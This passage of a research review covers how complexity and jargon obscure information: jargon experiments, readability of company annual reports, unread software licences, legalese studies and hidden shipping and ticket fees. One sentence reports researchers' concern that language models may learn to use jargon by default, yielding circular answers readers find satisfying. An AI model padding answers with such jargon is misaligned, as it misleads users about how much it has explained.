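| Complete | No clear change | -0.55 | -0.39 | -0.83 |

When jargon replaced plain words in circular explanations, readers found them more satisfying but harder to understand. Jargon never made any explanation easier to understand, and it either left readers' satisfaction with the better explanations unchanged or reduced it. Both groups of earlier researchers could therefore be right about the texts they had used.

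Cruz and Lombrozo propose that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume that the unfamiliar term fills it. In a fourth experiment, 1,014 people also rated how many gaps each explanation had. Adding jargon to circular explanations made them seem to have fewer gaps, which accounted for over half of the rise in satisfaction. Perceived expertise does not seem to explain the rise, because readers also took jargon in complete explanations as a sign that the writer was an expert, yet found those explanations no more satisfying.

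In another experiment, Cruz and Lombrozo made meaningless terms by scrambling the letters of real words, turning "hydrolysis" into "dryholysis", and readers still preferred the circular explanations that contained them. The effect also appeared in mock social media posts, where no questions drew participants' attention to the jargon.

The same people rated gaps and satisfaction at the same time, so someone who liked an explanation might have reported fewer gaps for that reason. Two further experiments partly answer this objection by making readers confront the gap. In one, people read an explanation, rated it, and then tried to answer a question about the mechanism, which circular explanations leave out. The advantage that jargon gave circular explanations fell from about 0.95 points to 0.55. In the other, people wrote their own explanations of what they had read about, and the advantage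 fell from about 1.1 points to 0.5. Both exercises cut the effect roughly in half, so some of the illusion remained.

Writing also changed what people thought of their own abilities. At first, those who had read jargon expected to write better explanations than those who had read plain text. After trying, people lowered their self-ratings for the topics with jargon and raised them for the others. Among the 374 people who had written usable explanations, Cruz and Lombrozo found that only 22 percent of the explanations written after reading jargon contained any. When people dropped the jargon, their forecasts of how others would rate their work were no better than chance before writing and slightly better afterward.

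Participants generally underrated their own explanations, although Cruz and Lombrozo had expected those who had read jargon to overrate theirs. The 421 people who judged these explanations gave higher marks to those that kept the jargon, so its appeal can pass from one reader to the next.

Cruz and Lombrozo think that it may be rational for readers to like jargon. A reader may take an unfamiliar term as a placeholder for something that experts understand, and jargon made participants keener to consult an expert before deciding whether an explanation was true. Cruz and Lombrozo (2024) listed this deference among the harmful effects of jargon in an earlier conference abstract, *The effect of jargon on perceptions of explanation quality*, but their later paper calls it arguably beneficial. Deference will help readers only if they have an expert to ask.

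### When capable readers skip the report

Receivers in the arithmetic game gained nothing by agreeing with one another, but investors sometimes do. Someone who plans to sell a share next month cares what other investors will think of it by then. John Maynard Keynes compared this to a beauty contest in which entrants win by picking the faces that other entrants pick. *Coordinated Inattention and Disclosure Complexity* (Qu, Williams and colleagues, 2025) proves that in such settings, people who could understand a disclosure may choose not to read it because others will not understand it.

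A related experiment by Banerjee, Qu and Zhao (2018), in *Clarity Trumps Content*, uses a payoff rule that shows how this can happen. Each player picks a number *a* and loses

(1 − r) × (a − θ)² + r × (a − b)²,

where θ is the true value, b is the other player's choice, and r is the importance of matching the other player.

Suppose r is 0.8, both players expect a value of 50, and a disclosure will show that the true value is either 40 or 60. If one player cannot understand the disclosure and stays at 50, a capable player who reads it and learns that the value is 60 should move only to 52, and loses 16 points. Without reading it, the capable player would stay at 50 and lose 20, so reading saves only 4 points. If the other player had also read the disclosure and moved to 60, reading it would have cut the capable player's loss from 100 to zero. A disclosure that takes 10 points' worth of effort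 to read is therefore worth reading only if the other player reads and understands it too.

In the laboratory, Qu and colleagues found that capable participants analysed a disclosure less often when they had a reason to match others, especially if they thought the others would not understand it. The effect largely disappeared when the disclosures were simpler, according to *Complex disclosures can backfire, even for sophisticated investors* (2026), a summary from the University of South Florida, one of the researchers' universities.

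This complicates models that rely on expert readers. In Aghamolla and Smith's model of company reports, some managers avoid padding because they fear sophisticated investors will recognise it. If those investors stop reading because nobody else can follow the report, managers have less reason to avoid padding.

Overconfidence can make people trust a wrong calculation, but it can also make them more willing to attempt one. Qu and colleagues found that participants overestimated their own ability to understand disclosures, and that capable participants overestimated other people's. Both mistakes were associated with more reading.

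Banerjee and colleagues offered players two information sources that cost the same and were equally useful for estimating the true value. One was precise, but each player interpreted it differently. Players interpreted the other, less precise source in much the same way. Players with a strong reason to match each other ignored the precise source, even when information was so cheap that theory predicted they would buy both. Banerjee and colleagues see a similar pattern in Nintendo's share price, which more than doubled after the release of the game *Pokémon Go* in 2016, although Nintendo's financial statements indicated that it neither made nor owned the game. This example is weaker evidence than the experiment because many buyers may never have opened the statements.

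Coordinated inattention is mainly a problem in markets where people gain by anticipating each other. Someone choosing between two loans does not benefit from sharing other borrowers' misunderstandings, so the result has little bearing on the forty-page contract.

### From the laboratory to real documents

The arithmetic game was harder than real life in some ways. A borrower can take a contract home, use a calculator and ask a friend, while receivers had a minute and nothing to write on. They also had little reason to try hard, since a guess that was off by one point cost them about five cents.

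In other ways the game was much easier. Receivers knew exactly what the sender wanted, that the answer was a whole number from 1 to 10, and that the report contained nothing but the answer. They learned the truth within a minute or so. Borrowers with the forty-page contract have to discover that there is a total to work out, and may never learn whether they got it right. Naivety is therefore likely to be more common among borrowers than among the participants, especially as borrowers cannot be sure that the complexity is needless. Investors cannot be sure of this either, since some of the complex reports that Aghamolla and Smith describe are meant to inform.

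It is harder to say whether overconfidence is also more common outside the laboratory. Jin and colleagues note that people tend to be more overconfident about harder tasks, and that the arithmetic of insurance or credit is far harder than adding twenty small numbers. They cite a 2017 study by Saurabh Bhargava, George Loewenstein and Justin Sydnor of 23,894 employees choosing among health plans that differed only in premiums and in how they split costs. Most chose a plan that was worse than another available plan no matter how much care they needed, and these mistakes cost them the equivalent of 24 percent of their premiums. People clearly get such sums wrong even when their own money is at stake, but the figures do not show that overconfidence was the cause. Jin and colleagues also leave open whether overconfidence affects how people read difficult language or vague statements.

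The jargon experiments are less like reading a contract. Participants rated short texts and how well they understood them, but they made no decision based on the texts, and nobody tested their understanding. They had no reason to think that the writer wanted to mislead them, and Cruz and Lombrozo expect that more sceptical readers might respond differently. A long loan contract also usually contains the details, so it is more like the complete explanations in the experiments than the circular ones. The experiments give little reason to think that a phrase like "disbursement adjustment" makes borrowers happier with a contract, although it may well stop them from understanding it.

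The results apply better to a short answer to a "why" question. If a bank tells a rejected applicant that it refused the loan because a "composite risk index" was too high, it has given a circular explanation with jargon added, and the applicant may find it more satisfying than a plain statement that the bank thought the loan too risky. Cruz and Lombrozo raise a similar concern about language models, which may learn from their training data that people like jargon and use it by default. They did not test any models, and their experiments cannot show whether a reader who finds such an answer satisfying would also act on it.

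## Do companies write harder reports when they have something to hide?

Researchers who study real company reports cannot rule out necessary complexity the way Jin and colleagues did in the laboratory. Instead, they check across many companies whether reports are harder to read when the news is bad, as would be expected if managers write to conceal.

*Annual Report Readability, Current Earnings, and Earnings Persistence* (Li, 2006) studied 55,719 annual reports that US companies filed between 1994 and 2004. The reports were 10-Ks, which listed companies must file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies with lower earnings filed reports that were harder to read, and profits lasted longer at companies with easier reports. The published version, Li (2008), reports the same two main results. Both have held up in part, but later researchers dispute what Li was measuring.

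### The Fog index

Li measured difficulty mainly with the Fog index, which Robert Gunning devised in 1952. It is a readability score, a number computed from surface features of a text such as sentence length and word length:

Fog = 0.4 × (words per sentence + percentage of complex words)

A complex word is one with three or more syllables. The result is supposed to be the number of years of schooling a reader of average intelligence needs to understand the text on first reading.

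An invented company could describe a bad year like this: "Sales fell last year. Our largest customer left in May, and we have not found a firm to replace it." The passage has 20 words in two sentences, or 10 per sentence. Only "customer" has three syllables, so 5 percent of the words are complex. The Fog score is 0.4 × (10 + 5) = 6.

The company could also write: "Revenue declined during the period because the company's principal customer discontinued its relationship with us in May, and we have not identified a comparable replacement." This one sentence has 25 words, and 10 of them, or 40 percent, are complex. Fog is now 0.4 × (25 + 40) = 26, although the news is the same.

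On the usual scale, a score of 12 to 14 is ideal and a score of 18 or higher is unreadable. The annual reports Li studied averaged 19.4, while the *Wall Street Journal*'s editorials from June 2005 averaged 15.2.

### What Li found

The link between current earnings and Fog was real but tiny. A company earning 11 percent of its assets, better than three-quarters of the sample, had a report that scored about 0.05 points lower than that of a company that broke even, equivalent to roughly one fewer complex word in every 800. Reports typically differed from the average by 1.4 points, so knowing a company's earnings barely helps predict how foggy its report will be.

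The difference in length was larger. Li's figures imply that loss-making companies wrote reports about 20 percent longer than those of similar profitable companies. Li considers this difference small too, but it would add more than 4,000 words to a report of median length.

Li did not expect managers to gain much by hiding current earnings in difficult prose, since readers can find them in the accounts anyway. Managers have more reason to obscure whether a good year will be repeated. Among profitable companies, an increase in Fog from 18.4 to 20.2, the range of the middle half of the sample, was associated with about five cents less of each dollar of profit carrying over to the next year. This makes Fog about as informative as the size of a company's accruals (the part of its profit that has not yet arrived or left as cash), which accounting researchers already treat as a sign that profits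 may not last.

Li also tested several other predictions, with mixed results.

| If managers write to hide bad news | Li's result |
|---|---|
| Companies with low earnings write harder reports | Yes, but the difference is tiny |
| Companies whose profits will fade write harder reports | Yes |
| Companies whose losses will last write harder reports | Little evidence of this |
| Companies whose profits will fade use more words like "because", to explain things away | Yes |
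| Companies with low earnings write as liars do in psychology experiments, with fewer first-person words and fewer words like "except" | No, they use more of both |
| Share prices respond late to what hard reports imply about future earnings | No sign of this over four years |

The result for lasting losses fits the theory poorly, because managers with that kind of news have as much to hide as anyone. So does the result for share prices, because shares in companies that wrote difficult reports should have done worse later if investors were slow to see through them. Li calls the benefit to managers a puzzle. The test based on liars' language is the weakest of the six, because psychologists developed it by studying individuals, while teams of managers and lawyers write annual reports.

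Most of the link between earnings and Fog came from the management's discussion and analysis, the section of the report in which managers explain the company's results and outlook. We would expect to find concealment there, because managers have more freedom in that section than in the notes to the accounts. But Fog in this section also rose much more steeply with volatile earnings than it did in the report as a whole. Managers may simply have more to explain there after an eventful year.

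### What readability scores miss

Fog treats every long word as difficult. The sentence "The company is operating under a financial agreement" scores 23, while "We wrote puts on our own stock and rolled the swap at par" scores 5, less than the plain passage about the lost customer. Loughran and McDonald (2014) argue in *Measuring Readability in Financial Disclosures* that this makes the index unsuitable for business documents. Annual reports contain roughly 48,000 different complex words, but just 52 of them make up more than a quarter of the occurrences Fog counts. Readers of annual reports have no trouble with these words, which include "financial", "company", "interest" and "agreement".

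Sentence length is a more reasonable measure, but sentence endings are hard to detect by computer in a document as complicated as a 10-K. *Textual Analysis in Finance* (Loughran and McDonald, 2020) reports that the program Li used systematically understates Fog in such documents. This could create a link between Fog and earnings if the error varied with a report's layout, rather than being the same size in every report, and companies laid out their reports differently in bad years.

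Li got similar results from two other readability scores, but this is weak confirmation because most such scores are calculated from the same inputs. Loughran and McDonald found a correlation of 0.96 between Fog and the Flesch index across 165,079 annual reports, so if one measures the wrong thing, the other probably does too.

Loughran and McDonald recommend using the size of the computer file instead. After companies filed larger 10-Ks, their share prices were more volatile, their next earnings differed more from expectations, and analysts' forecasts varied more. File size is also easy to measure, because nobody has to decide what counts as a sentence or a hard word.

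But a company with lawsuits, leases and foreign subsidiaries needs a larger file than one without them, and pictures can also make a file large. In 2014, Loughran and McDonald tried to rule out the company's complexity as the explanation, but their *Measuring Firm Complexity* (2023) uses file size as one indicator of that complexity. It quotes a 2016 review by Christian Leuz and Peter Wysocki, who consider it impossible to disentangle a company's documents from its business. So even if file size predicts investors' uncertainty better than Fog does, a large file is not evidence that anyone padded it.

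### When the numbers disappear

Researchers usually delete numbers from a report before they compute its Fog. Siano and Wysocki (2019), in *The Primacy of Numbers in Financial and Accounting Disclosures*, show that this can affect the results. They repeated Li's analysis on 63,119 annual reports from 1994 to 2017 and found the same link between low profits and high Fog in the management's discussion. When they controlled for the ratio of numbers to words, the link became much weaker, and in some versions of the analysis it disappeared. It also disappeared in about 20,000 quarterly reports from 1987 to 1993, before Li's data begin.

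Sentences with figures tend to use shorter words. Siano and Wysocki checked this in 1,095 *Wall Street Journal* articles on subjects like trade and monetary policy, whose writers had no company results to protect. Sentences without figures scored almost four points higher on Fog. Profitable companies put more figures in their text, so their reports score as more readable even if their managers make no effort to be clear.

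Managers of less profitable companies may still be hiding bad news. Suppose a manager replaces "sales fell 12 percent to $40 million" with "sales were adversely affected by competitive conditions". The new sentence has no figures and a higher Fog. In a statistical analysis that controls for the number of figures, the missing figures will account for the higher Fog, and the link between Fog and bad news will disappear, even though the manager removed the figures to hide the news. Siano and Wysocki leave open whether figures cause plain language or managers choose both together. Their result is a good reason to stop treating Fog as a measure of concealment and to look at what a company leaves vague.

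Siano and Wysocki also cast doubt on a well-known result. Reuven Lehavy, Feng Li and Kenneth Merkley reported in 2011 that more analysts follow companies with harder reports, which suggested that investors were paying professionals to read for them. Once Siano and Wysocki allowed for how many numbers a report contained, Fog no longer predicted how many analysts followed a company. Experiments are better evidence that readers turn to other sources, because the experimenter decides how hard the text is. In a 2017 experiment, Asay, Elliott and Rennekamp found that people who had read a less readable disclosure relied more on outside information when valuing the company. If investors behave the same way, a manager who writes obscurely gives up some control over what they believe.

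### Separating information from obfuscation

A single difficulty score cannot separate the two parts of complexity that Aghamolla and Smith's model distinguishes, useful detail and padding, although they should have opposite effects on investors. In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) devised a way to estimate each part using earnings calls, the quarterly telephone conferences in which managers present results and then answer analysts' questions.

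Analysts have little reason to be obscure, since they want an answer. If their questions are complicated, the business probably is too. Bushee and colleagues used this to estimate how complicated managers' language needed to be:

1. They computed Fog separately for the managers' presentation, the managers' answers and the analysts' questions.
2. Across all the calls, they estimated how managers' Fog varied with analysts' Fog and with signs of a complicated business, such as acquisitions, debt, research spending and restructuring.
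3. For each call, they used this relationship to predict the managers' Fog. The prediction is the information component.
4. They subtracted the prediction from the managers' actual Fog. The remainder is the obfuscation component.

Suppose analysts' questions to one company score 11, and managers of similar companies usually score 13 when they face such questions. If this company's managers score 15, the method counts 13 points as information and 2 as obfuscation. At another company, the questions score 14 and managers in that position usually score 15. If its managers also score 15, the method measures no obfuscation. Managers who speak more plainly than predicted get a negative obfuscation score.

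Bushee and colleagues then compared both components with information asymmetry, which is how much more some traders know than others. They measured it by how far a company's share price moves for each dollar of shares traded. People are reluctant to trade with someone who may know more than they do, so when asymmetry is high, even a modest order can move the price. Asymmetry tended to be lower when the information component was higher, and to be higher when the obfuscation component was higher.

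The study covered 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, according to Arnold (2018), who summarised it for the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals. At median values, obfuscation reduced the liquidity of a company's shares, or how easily people can trade them, by as much as 12 percent. Companies with poor results used more complicated language, but some of that language was informative.

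The obfuscation component contains everything the prediction misses, including a chief executive's habit of talking in long sentences, so it doesn't measure intent. Managers can also influence the benchmark. Analysts may pick up a manager's jargon, or ask complicated follow-up questions because they can't get a clear answer, and the method would then count some obfuscation as information.

The link with asymmetry shows that the remainder is more than random noise. But a business could be complicated in a way the researchers did not measure. Its managers would then be harder to follow than predicted, and its shares would be harder for outsiders to value, even if no one was trying to confuse them.

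Bushee and Huang (2024), in *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, partly address this problem by comparing each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any speech habit or business feature that stays the same. In 29,664 calls from 2006 to 2016, more obfuscation than usual preceded weaker earnings growth over the next year, while more informative complexity than usual preceded stronger growth. Analysts lowered their forecasts after more obfuscation and raised them after more informative complexity. Managers' total Fog had hardly any connection with analysts' revisions, which suggests how much earlier studies may have missed by not separating the two components.

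Share prices fell in response to obfuscation within the three days around the call and did not drift further afterwards. Investors were slower to reward informative complexity, and prices rose only later, as analysts published their reports. Naive readers would be expected to do the reverse, because they should be too generous to an obscure speaker. But Bushee and Huang studied only companies with forecasts from at least three analysts, so their results may not apply to small companies that few analysts follow.

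Other recent work also finds that specialists benefit from difficult language. Barth, Mansouri and Woebbeking (2025) conclude that precise technical terms help managers and analysts exchange information on earnings calls, so a rule against them could leave the experts on a call worse informed. *The long-term consequences of disclosure complexity on a firm's information environment*, a University of Alabama dissertation, finds that investors are relatively well informed about companies with complex disclosures.

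### Why annual reports doubled in length

The median annual report grew from about 23,000 words in 1996 to nearly 50,000 in 2013, according to *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure* (Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence, 2017). At 250 words a minute, the later report takes more than three hours to read. Much of the added text was of little use to a reader. Sentences repeated within the same report grew from 800 words in total to almost 3,300. Boilerplate (stock phrases that most companies use) tripled, as did text carried over from the previous year's report.

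Dyer and colleagues examined 75,991 reports from 10,452 companies to find out what caused the trend. It was much the same when they followed a fixed set of companies, so newcomers to the stock market had not caused it. The researchers also couldn't explain it by companies becoming larger, more indebted or more complicated.

They then used a statistical method called latent Dirichlet allocation to work out what the reports were about. The method treats each document as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of words that tend to occur together. For example, a report might be 1.5 percent about pensions, a topic in which "actuarial" is a common word. The computer finds the groups of words, and people name them. To check that the groups made sense, Dyer and colleagues gave research assistants sets of six words, five of them from one topic, and asked them to spot the one that didn't belong.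 The assistants did best when the computer had sorted the text into 150 topics.

Three of the 150 topics accounted for virtually all of the growth:

- the fair value of assets and write-downs in their value, which companies discussed at more length after a new accounting standard on fair value;
- internal controls, the checks that a company runs on its own accounts, which the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made companies report on;
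- risk factors, which the SEC told companies to list in their annual reports.

In each case, the text grew sharply in the year the rule took effect. The text on these topics was also unusually repetitive, vague and hard to read, so it made the reports less clear as well as longer.

Companies wrote more on these subjects even when a rule had little to do with their business, and their text then contained especially large amounts of boilerplate, although this was less true for fair value. The emptiest text came from companies with little to report, which looks more like caution about breaking a rule than concealment. If concealment were the main cause, that text should have come from companies with a lot to hide on the subject.

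The new rules explain why reports got longer overall, but not why some companies' reports are longer than others' in the same year. Dyer and colleagues find that loss-making companies scored about 0.16 points higher on Fog than otherwise similar profitable ones, almost exactly Li's figure. Their reports were also about 26 percent longer. However, losses may lead a company to write more under the same rules, for instance because it has assets to write down.

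Required text may also make concealment easier. When every report is 50,000 words long, investors can't treat length as a sign of bad news, so a company with something to hide doesn't stand out. Unavoidable complexity likewise prevents unravelling, the process in which companies disclose information because investors would otherwise assume the worst.

### Changes that readers overlook

In a typical report, about two-thirds of the text is in sentences that reuse phrases from the year before. Readers will be tempted to skim, and may miss the few sentences that are new. In a 2020 study described by Loughran and McDonald, Lauren Cohen, Christopher Malloy and Quoc Nguyen tested whether investors miss them. They constructed a portfolio of shares in companies whose reports had barely changed and bets against companies that had rewritten theirs. After adjustment for risk, it beat the market by up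 to 1.88 percent a month, or about 25 percent a year if that rate continued.

Investors had apparently missed information that anyone could have found by comparing two documents. Few people may have looked, since the average company's 10-K is downloaded only about 28 times immediately after its release. The Fog index would not detect this problem, because a new sentence about a lawsuit can be short and plain and still go unread among thousands of old ones.

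Li may have found no delayed reaction in share prices because investors can see that a report is difficult and can learn what the company earned from other sources. To see what has changed, they also need last year's report. Text that stays the same for years can therefore hide a material fact better than jargon does. But the repetition may not be meant to hide anything, because a company's lawyers have good reason to keep wording that has caused no trouble. Cohen and colleagues' result is good evidence of overload, but we can infer little from it about motive.

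### Motive and its alternatives

The most direct evidence of intent comes from companies whose managers had an unusually strong reason to hide something. Li found that the link between hard-to-read reports and fading profits was stronger at companies whose executives held more unexercised stock options, which lose value if the share price falls. Kin Lo, Felipe Ramos and Rafael Rogo found in 2017 that the management's discussion was harder to read at companies that had probably adjusted their accounts to beat the previous year's earnings. Bushee and Huang, using their better measure, similarly found that obfuscation predicted weak growth more strongly when a company had only just beaten the previous year's earnings, or when accruals had made its profit look better.

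Poor writing alone does not easily explain these results. They are easier to explain if companies with stronger motives to hide things also have more complicated affairs. Executives may hold more options at young, fast-changing companies, and a company that has narrowly beaten its target may have had an unusual year. *Discussion of "Annual report readability, current earnings, and earnings persistence"* (Bloomfield, 2008) offers an innocent reason for length in particular: companies in difficulty need more words to explain what went wrong. A bad year gives a manager both something to hide and more to explain, so both accounts predict a link between bad results and long reports.

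Managers may also be unclear because they don't know what the next year will bring. Bushee and Huang found that managers who obfuscated on a call also gave less precise earnings forecasts. Those managers may have been reluctant to reveal what they knew, but managers who didn't know would also give vague forecasts and rambling answers, and weak growth might well follow.

Together, the studies make it likely that some managers obscure bad news on purpose, but they can't show how many do so or which ones. To find out, a researcher would have to compare a manager's wording with simpler wording that would have conveyed the same facts. Successive drafts of a report would show whether someone had replaced a plain sentence with an obscure one, but companies do not normally publish them.

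## How do contracts and price displays hide costs they disclose?

Analysts read company reports for a living, and other investors benefit when share prices reflect the analysts' findings. Consumer contracts have no such professional readers, but some lawyers and economists have hoped that careful shoppers protect other buyers in a similar way. Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde made this "informed minority" argument in 1979, reasoning that a seller who cannot tell readers from non-readers will offer everyone good terms to avoid losing the readers. Some American judges reason similarly. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), a federal appeals court enforced a software licence that the buyer said had been hidden from him, partly because it expected competition between vendors to protect consumers.

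### How many shoppers open the contract

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2009) checked whether software buyers include such a minority. They used January 2007 browsing records from 45,091 US households that had visited the websites of 66 software companies. The records showed every page a visitor opened and how long they stayed there. Each company posted its licence online but let customers buy or download without opening it.

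In an earlier version of Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), visitors opened the licence in 55 of 120,545 visits to software retailers, or 0.05 percent, and in 0.14 percent of visits to providers of free software. Even among people who had started to pay, only 6 of 3,534 had looked at the licence, or 0.17 percent. In half of the retail visits that included the licence, visitors spent 29 seconds or less on it, although the average licence had 2,277 words and would take eight to ten minutes to read. The published version covers 90 companies and finds that one or two shoppers in every thousand open the licence.

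Suppose 1,000 people want a $50 program that costs nothing to copy, and a year of technical support would cost the seller $10 per customer. If the licence includes support, the seller earns $40 from each customer, or $40,000 in total. If it doesn't, people who read the licence won't buy the program, but everyone else will still pay $50. If only two people read it, the seller earns $49,900 by leaving support out. Including support is more profitable only if more than 200 people read the licence.

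Bakos and colleagues estimated the cost of support from software companies' price lists and arrived at the same 20 percent threshold. The figure is rough, but it is about 200 times the readership they observed. A term that costs the seller less needs fewer readers to sustain it. One reader in a thousand might be enough for a term that costs 0.1 percent of the price, but the terms that matter most to buyers, such as support and warranties, are among the most expensive.

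Shoppers could also learn about the terms from someone else. The researchers checked visits to 25 consumer and technology websites for signs of this and found only three shoppers who had opened a page about licence terms. Sellers may still hold back because they fear for their reputation, but browsing records cannot test this. An earlier study by Marotta-Wurgler of 647 software licences found that almost all were harsher than the rules that would apply without a contract. Many stopped short of the harshest terms the law allows, however, so an unread contract is not necessarily terrible, even if readers do not restrain the seller.

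Opening a licence takes one click, and the 2014 version concludes that the obstacle is the effort of reading and understanding it. Clearer wording would reduce that effort, but shoppers who never open the licence would not know it had become clearer.

Terms that buyers ignore when they sign can also hurt them later. In four studies of people who had been deceived into a contract, Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019, *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*) found that the unread fine print harmed them psychologically once they discovered the deception. A borrower whose lender promised "no other fees" might find the documentation fee on page 29 and blame themselves for not reading.

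### What makes legal language hard

Some people do try to read their contracts. Martínez, Mollica and Gibson (2022), in *Poor writing, not specialized concepts, drives processing difficulty in legal language*, compared about 10 million words of contracts with nine other kinds of English, and found far more rare jargon, passive verbs, unusual capital letters and centre-embedded clauses in the contracts. A centre-embedded clause interrupts the sentence that contains it. For example, the lender's contract might read:

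"The servicing charge, which includes any amount that the lender, having given notice under clause 9, adds for late payment, is due monthly."

Readers have to remember "the servicing charge" through two interruptions before they learn that it is due monthly. A plainer version has the same content: "The servicing charge is due monthly. It includes any amount the lender adds for late payment. The lender must first give notice under clause 9."

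In two experiments with 184 people, participants remembered and understood less of a contract when it had these features, and centre-embedding harmed memory the most. An earlier experiment, *What did I sign?* (2021), found that people with more language experience understood contracts better, but that legal wording hindered them about as much as it hindered everyone else.

These results weaken the claim that contracts are hard to understand because law is full of specialised concepts. The plain versions expressed the same terms, so much of the difficulty was unnecessary. But they were still not easy. According to MIT News' *Even lawyers don’t like legalese* (2023), people without legal training recalled about 38 percent of a passage in legal language and 45 to 50 percent of the plain version, so a borrower may still forget half of a well-written contract.

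### Whether lawyers write this way on purpose

Martínez, Mollica and Gibson then asked why lawyers write like this. They considered five explanations:

- Lawyers know the language so well that they don't notice how hard it is for others.
- They copy old contracts.
- They want to sound like lawyers to their colleagues.
- They want to protect their fees by making legal work look difficult.
- The content is too complicated for plain language.

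Researchers tested how well 105 US lawyers remembered text written in legal and plain language. The lawyers recalled about 45 percent of the legal version and more than 50 percent of the plain one. Another group of more than 100 lawyers rated contracts written in both styles. They thought the plain contracts were better written, just as enforceable and more likely to win a client's agreement, and they were more willing to hire the person who wrote them. MIT News reports that these findings essentially ruled out every explanation except copying for why lawyers write in legal language. Lawyers may reuse a contract because it has already held up in court, and add new conditions in the middle of its sentences.

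Ken Adams, who writes manuals on drafting contracts, disputes this in Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*. He argues that the researchers' legal passages were so extreme that even traditional lawyers could reject them. One used the phrase "inter se", which he found in only 21 of the contracts companies filed with the US securities regulator over 60 days. The passage he examined also lacked phrases such as "indemnify and hold harmless", which lawyers are reluctant to give up because they believe the exact words have legal effect. In his experience, plenty of lawyers choose legal language when they write something new. His experience is not survey evidence, but his point about the samples is a good reason to doubt that lawyers prefer plain English as strongly as the ratings suggest.

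A later experiment also counts against part of the copying explanation. In *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024), 200 laypeople wrote either a law against a crime, such as arson or bribery, or a story about someone committing it. They used centre-embedding in 48.1 percent of sentences in the laws and 5.8 percent in the stories. In half of the tasks, participants wrote a short version first and then added conditions to it, but this did not increase embedding.

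Stories and laws differ in many ways, so another 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's explanation of the same law for foreign visitors. The gap was smaller but still large, at 54.6 percent for the laws and 25.7 percent for the explanations. Martínez and colleagues conclude that people use convoluted sentences to give a text authority, much as they use rhyme in a magic spell.

The experiment tested only whether editing creates new difficult sentences, so lawyers could still inherit old ones from earlier contracts. It also concerned criminal laws, and people may write differently when they draft a loan agreement. But the participants produced the most troublesome feature of legal language even though they had nothing to gain from confusing a reader, which is strong evidence that difficult wording can come from convention alone.

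The experiments tell us less about the companies that use the contracts. None of the five explanations was that a client wants the other side to misunderstand, and a lawyer who prefers to sign plain contracts may work for a lender that doesn't want its borrowers to have them. A company may also have inherited a template that happens to hide its fees, which gives it little reason to pay for a new one. Difficult sentences alone are therefore poor evidence of strategic complexity. Splitting one fee into four parts on four distant pages is more suspicious, because the writers in these experiments did nothing like it.

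### Shipping charges in online auctions

Prices are easier to study than contracts because a researcher can change how a seller displays a charge and see what people pay. In an early example, *A Test of the Revenue Equivalence Theorem using Field Experiments on eBay*, Hossain and Morgan auctioned 40 music CDs and 40 Xbox games. They kept the lowest possible total price fixed and varied how much of it was shipping. A seller can set a $4 minimum, for instance, with a $4 opening bid and free shipping, or with a one-cent opening bid and $3.99 shipping. Bidders who add up the two parts should treat these offers as identical. But the auctions with low opening bids and high shipping charges attracted more bidders, attracted them earlier, and brought in more money, according to a press release on Newswise.

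Bidders might have overlooked the shipping charge, or they might have noticed it and treated it as a separate kind of expense. To tell which, researchers also have to vary how visible the charge is. Brown, Hossain and Morgan (2010), in *Shrouded Attributes and Information Suppression*, did this using their own auctions and naturally occurring changes in online markets. Raising the shipping charge increased the seller's revenue when the charge was hidden. In an earlier working paper with the same main title, Hossain and Morgan found that moving part of the price into shipping no longer benefited the seller when the charge was displayed prominently. Bidders who kept shipping in a separate mental account should still have overspent, so inattention is the better explanation.

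Brown and colleagues also found that sellers with low shipping charges did better when they disclosed them. Some bidders must therefore have suspected that hidden charges were high, as the unravelling argument predicts, but their suspicion was too weak to stop sellers with high charges from profiting by hiding them.

The early experiments covered few products. In *Learning from Seller Experiments in Online Markets* (2011), Einav, Kuchler and colleagues looked for cases in which an eBay seller had listed the same item several times on different terms. They found 244,119 suitable sets of listings from 2009, and the shipping fee varied in more than 17,000 of them. If buyers took full account of shipping, a $2 increase in the fee should lower the winning bid by $2. Buyers did not take full account of it, which confirms the earlier results across a much wider range of goods. The evidence is less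 reliable in one respect, because sellers chose when to change their fees and may have raised them when demand was strong.

### Fees that appear at the checkout

The largest experiment took place at StubHub, a website where people resell tickets to concerts and sports events. StubHub charges buyers a fee of about 15 percent on top of the seller's price. From January 2014, the prices it first showed buyers included this fee. For about ten days in August 2015, it randomly assigned half of its US visitors to a display that left out the fee until they had chosen a ticket and reached the checkout. This is called drip pricing. Both groups saw the same tickets, were charged the same fees and could see the full price before paying.

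Blake, Moshary and colleagues (2020), in *Price Salience and Product Choice*, analysed the results for several million visitors.

| Outcome over the experiment | Effect of showing the fee late |
|---|---|
| Revenue per visitor | +20.6% |
| Chance of buying at least once | +14.1% |
| Amount spent by those who bought | +5.4% |
| Number of seats bought by those who bought | -2.3% |

Showing the fee only at checkout brought in more buyers and led them to choose more expensive tickets. Someone willing to spend $100 might pick a ticket listed at $100, discover at checkout that it costs $115, and buy it anyway. If they could start over without trouble or hesitation, they would go back and find one listed at $87, which comes to about $100 with the fee. Buyers who saw the fee late were more likely to buy seats in the first four rows.

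More expensive tickets account for at least 28 percent of the extra revenue. The true share is probably higher, because showing fees late also led people to buy who would otherwise have bought nothing. These buyers tend to choose cheap tickets, which lowers the average price and partly hides how much everyone else upgraded.

Browsing records show that the surprise came at the checkout. Among visitors looking at an event, 28.0 percent of those who would see the fees late clicked on a ticket, compared with 23.6 percent of the others. But among visitors who reached the checkout, only 18.5 percent of those who saw the fees late completed the purchase, compared with 33.4 percent of the others. Many people noticed the fee and left, but not enough to offset the larger number who had reached the checkout. Visitors who saw the fees late also went back to look at other tickets more often, sometimes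 repeatedly, which suggests that they found it hard to compare prices.

Experience with the site helped buyers only a little. Showing fees late raised revenue by 21.5 percent among new visitors and by 15.1 percent among those with at least ten recorded visits. The second estimate is imprecise, so the difference could be due to chance, but showing fees late also had less effect on whether regular visitors bought. People who bought when fees were shown late were slightly less likely than other buyers to stop using StubHub over the following year. However, the researchers could not track people who left the checkout in annoyance, so this doesn't show that customers were content.

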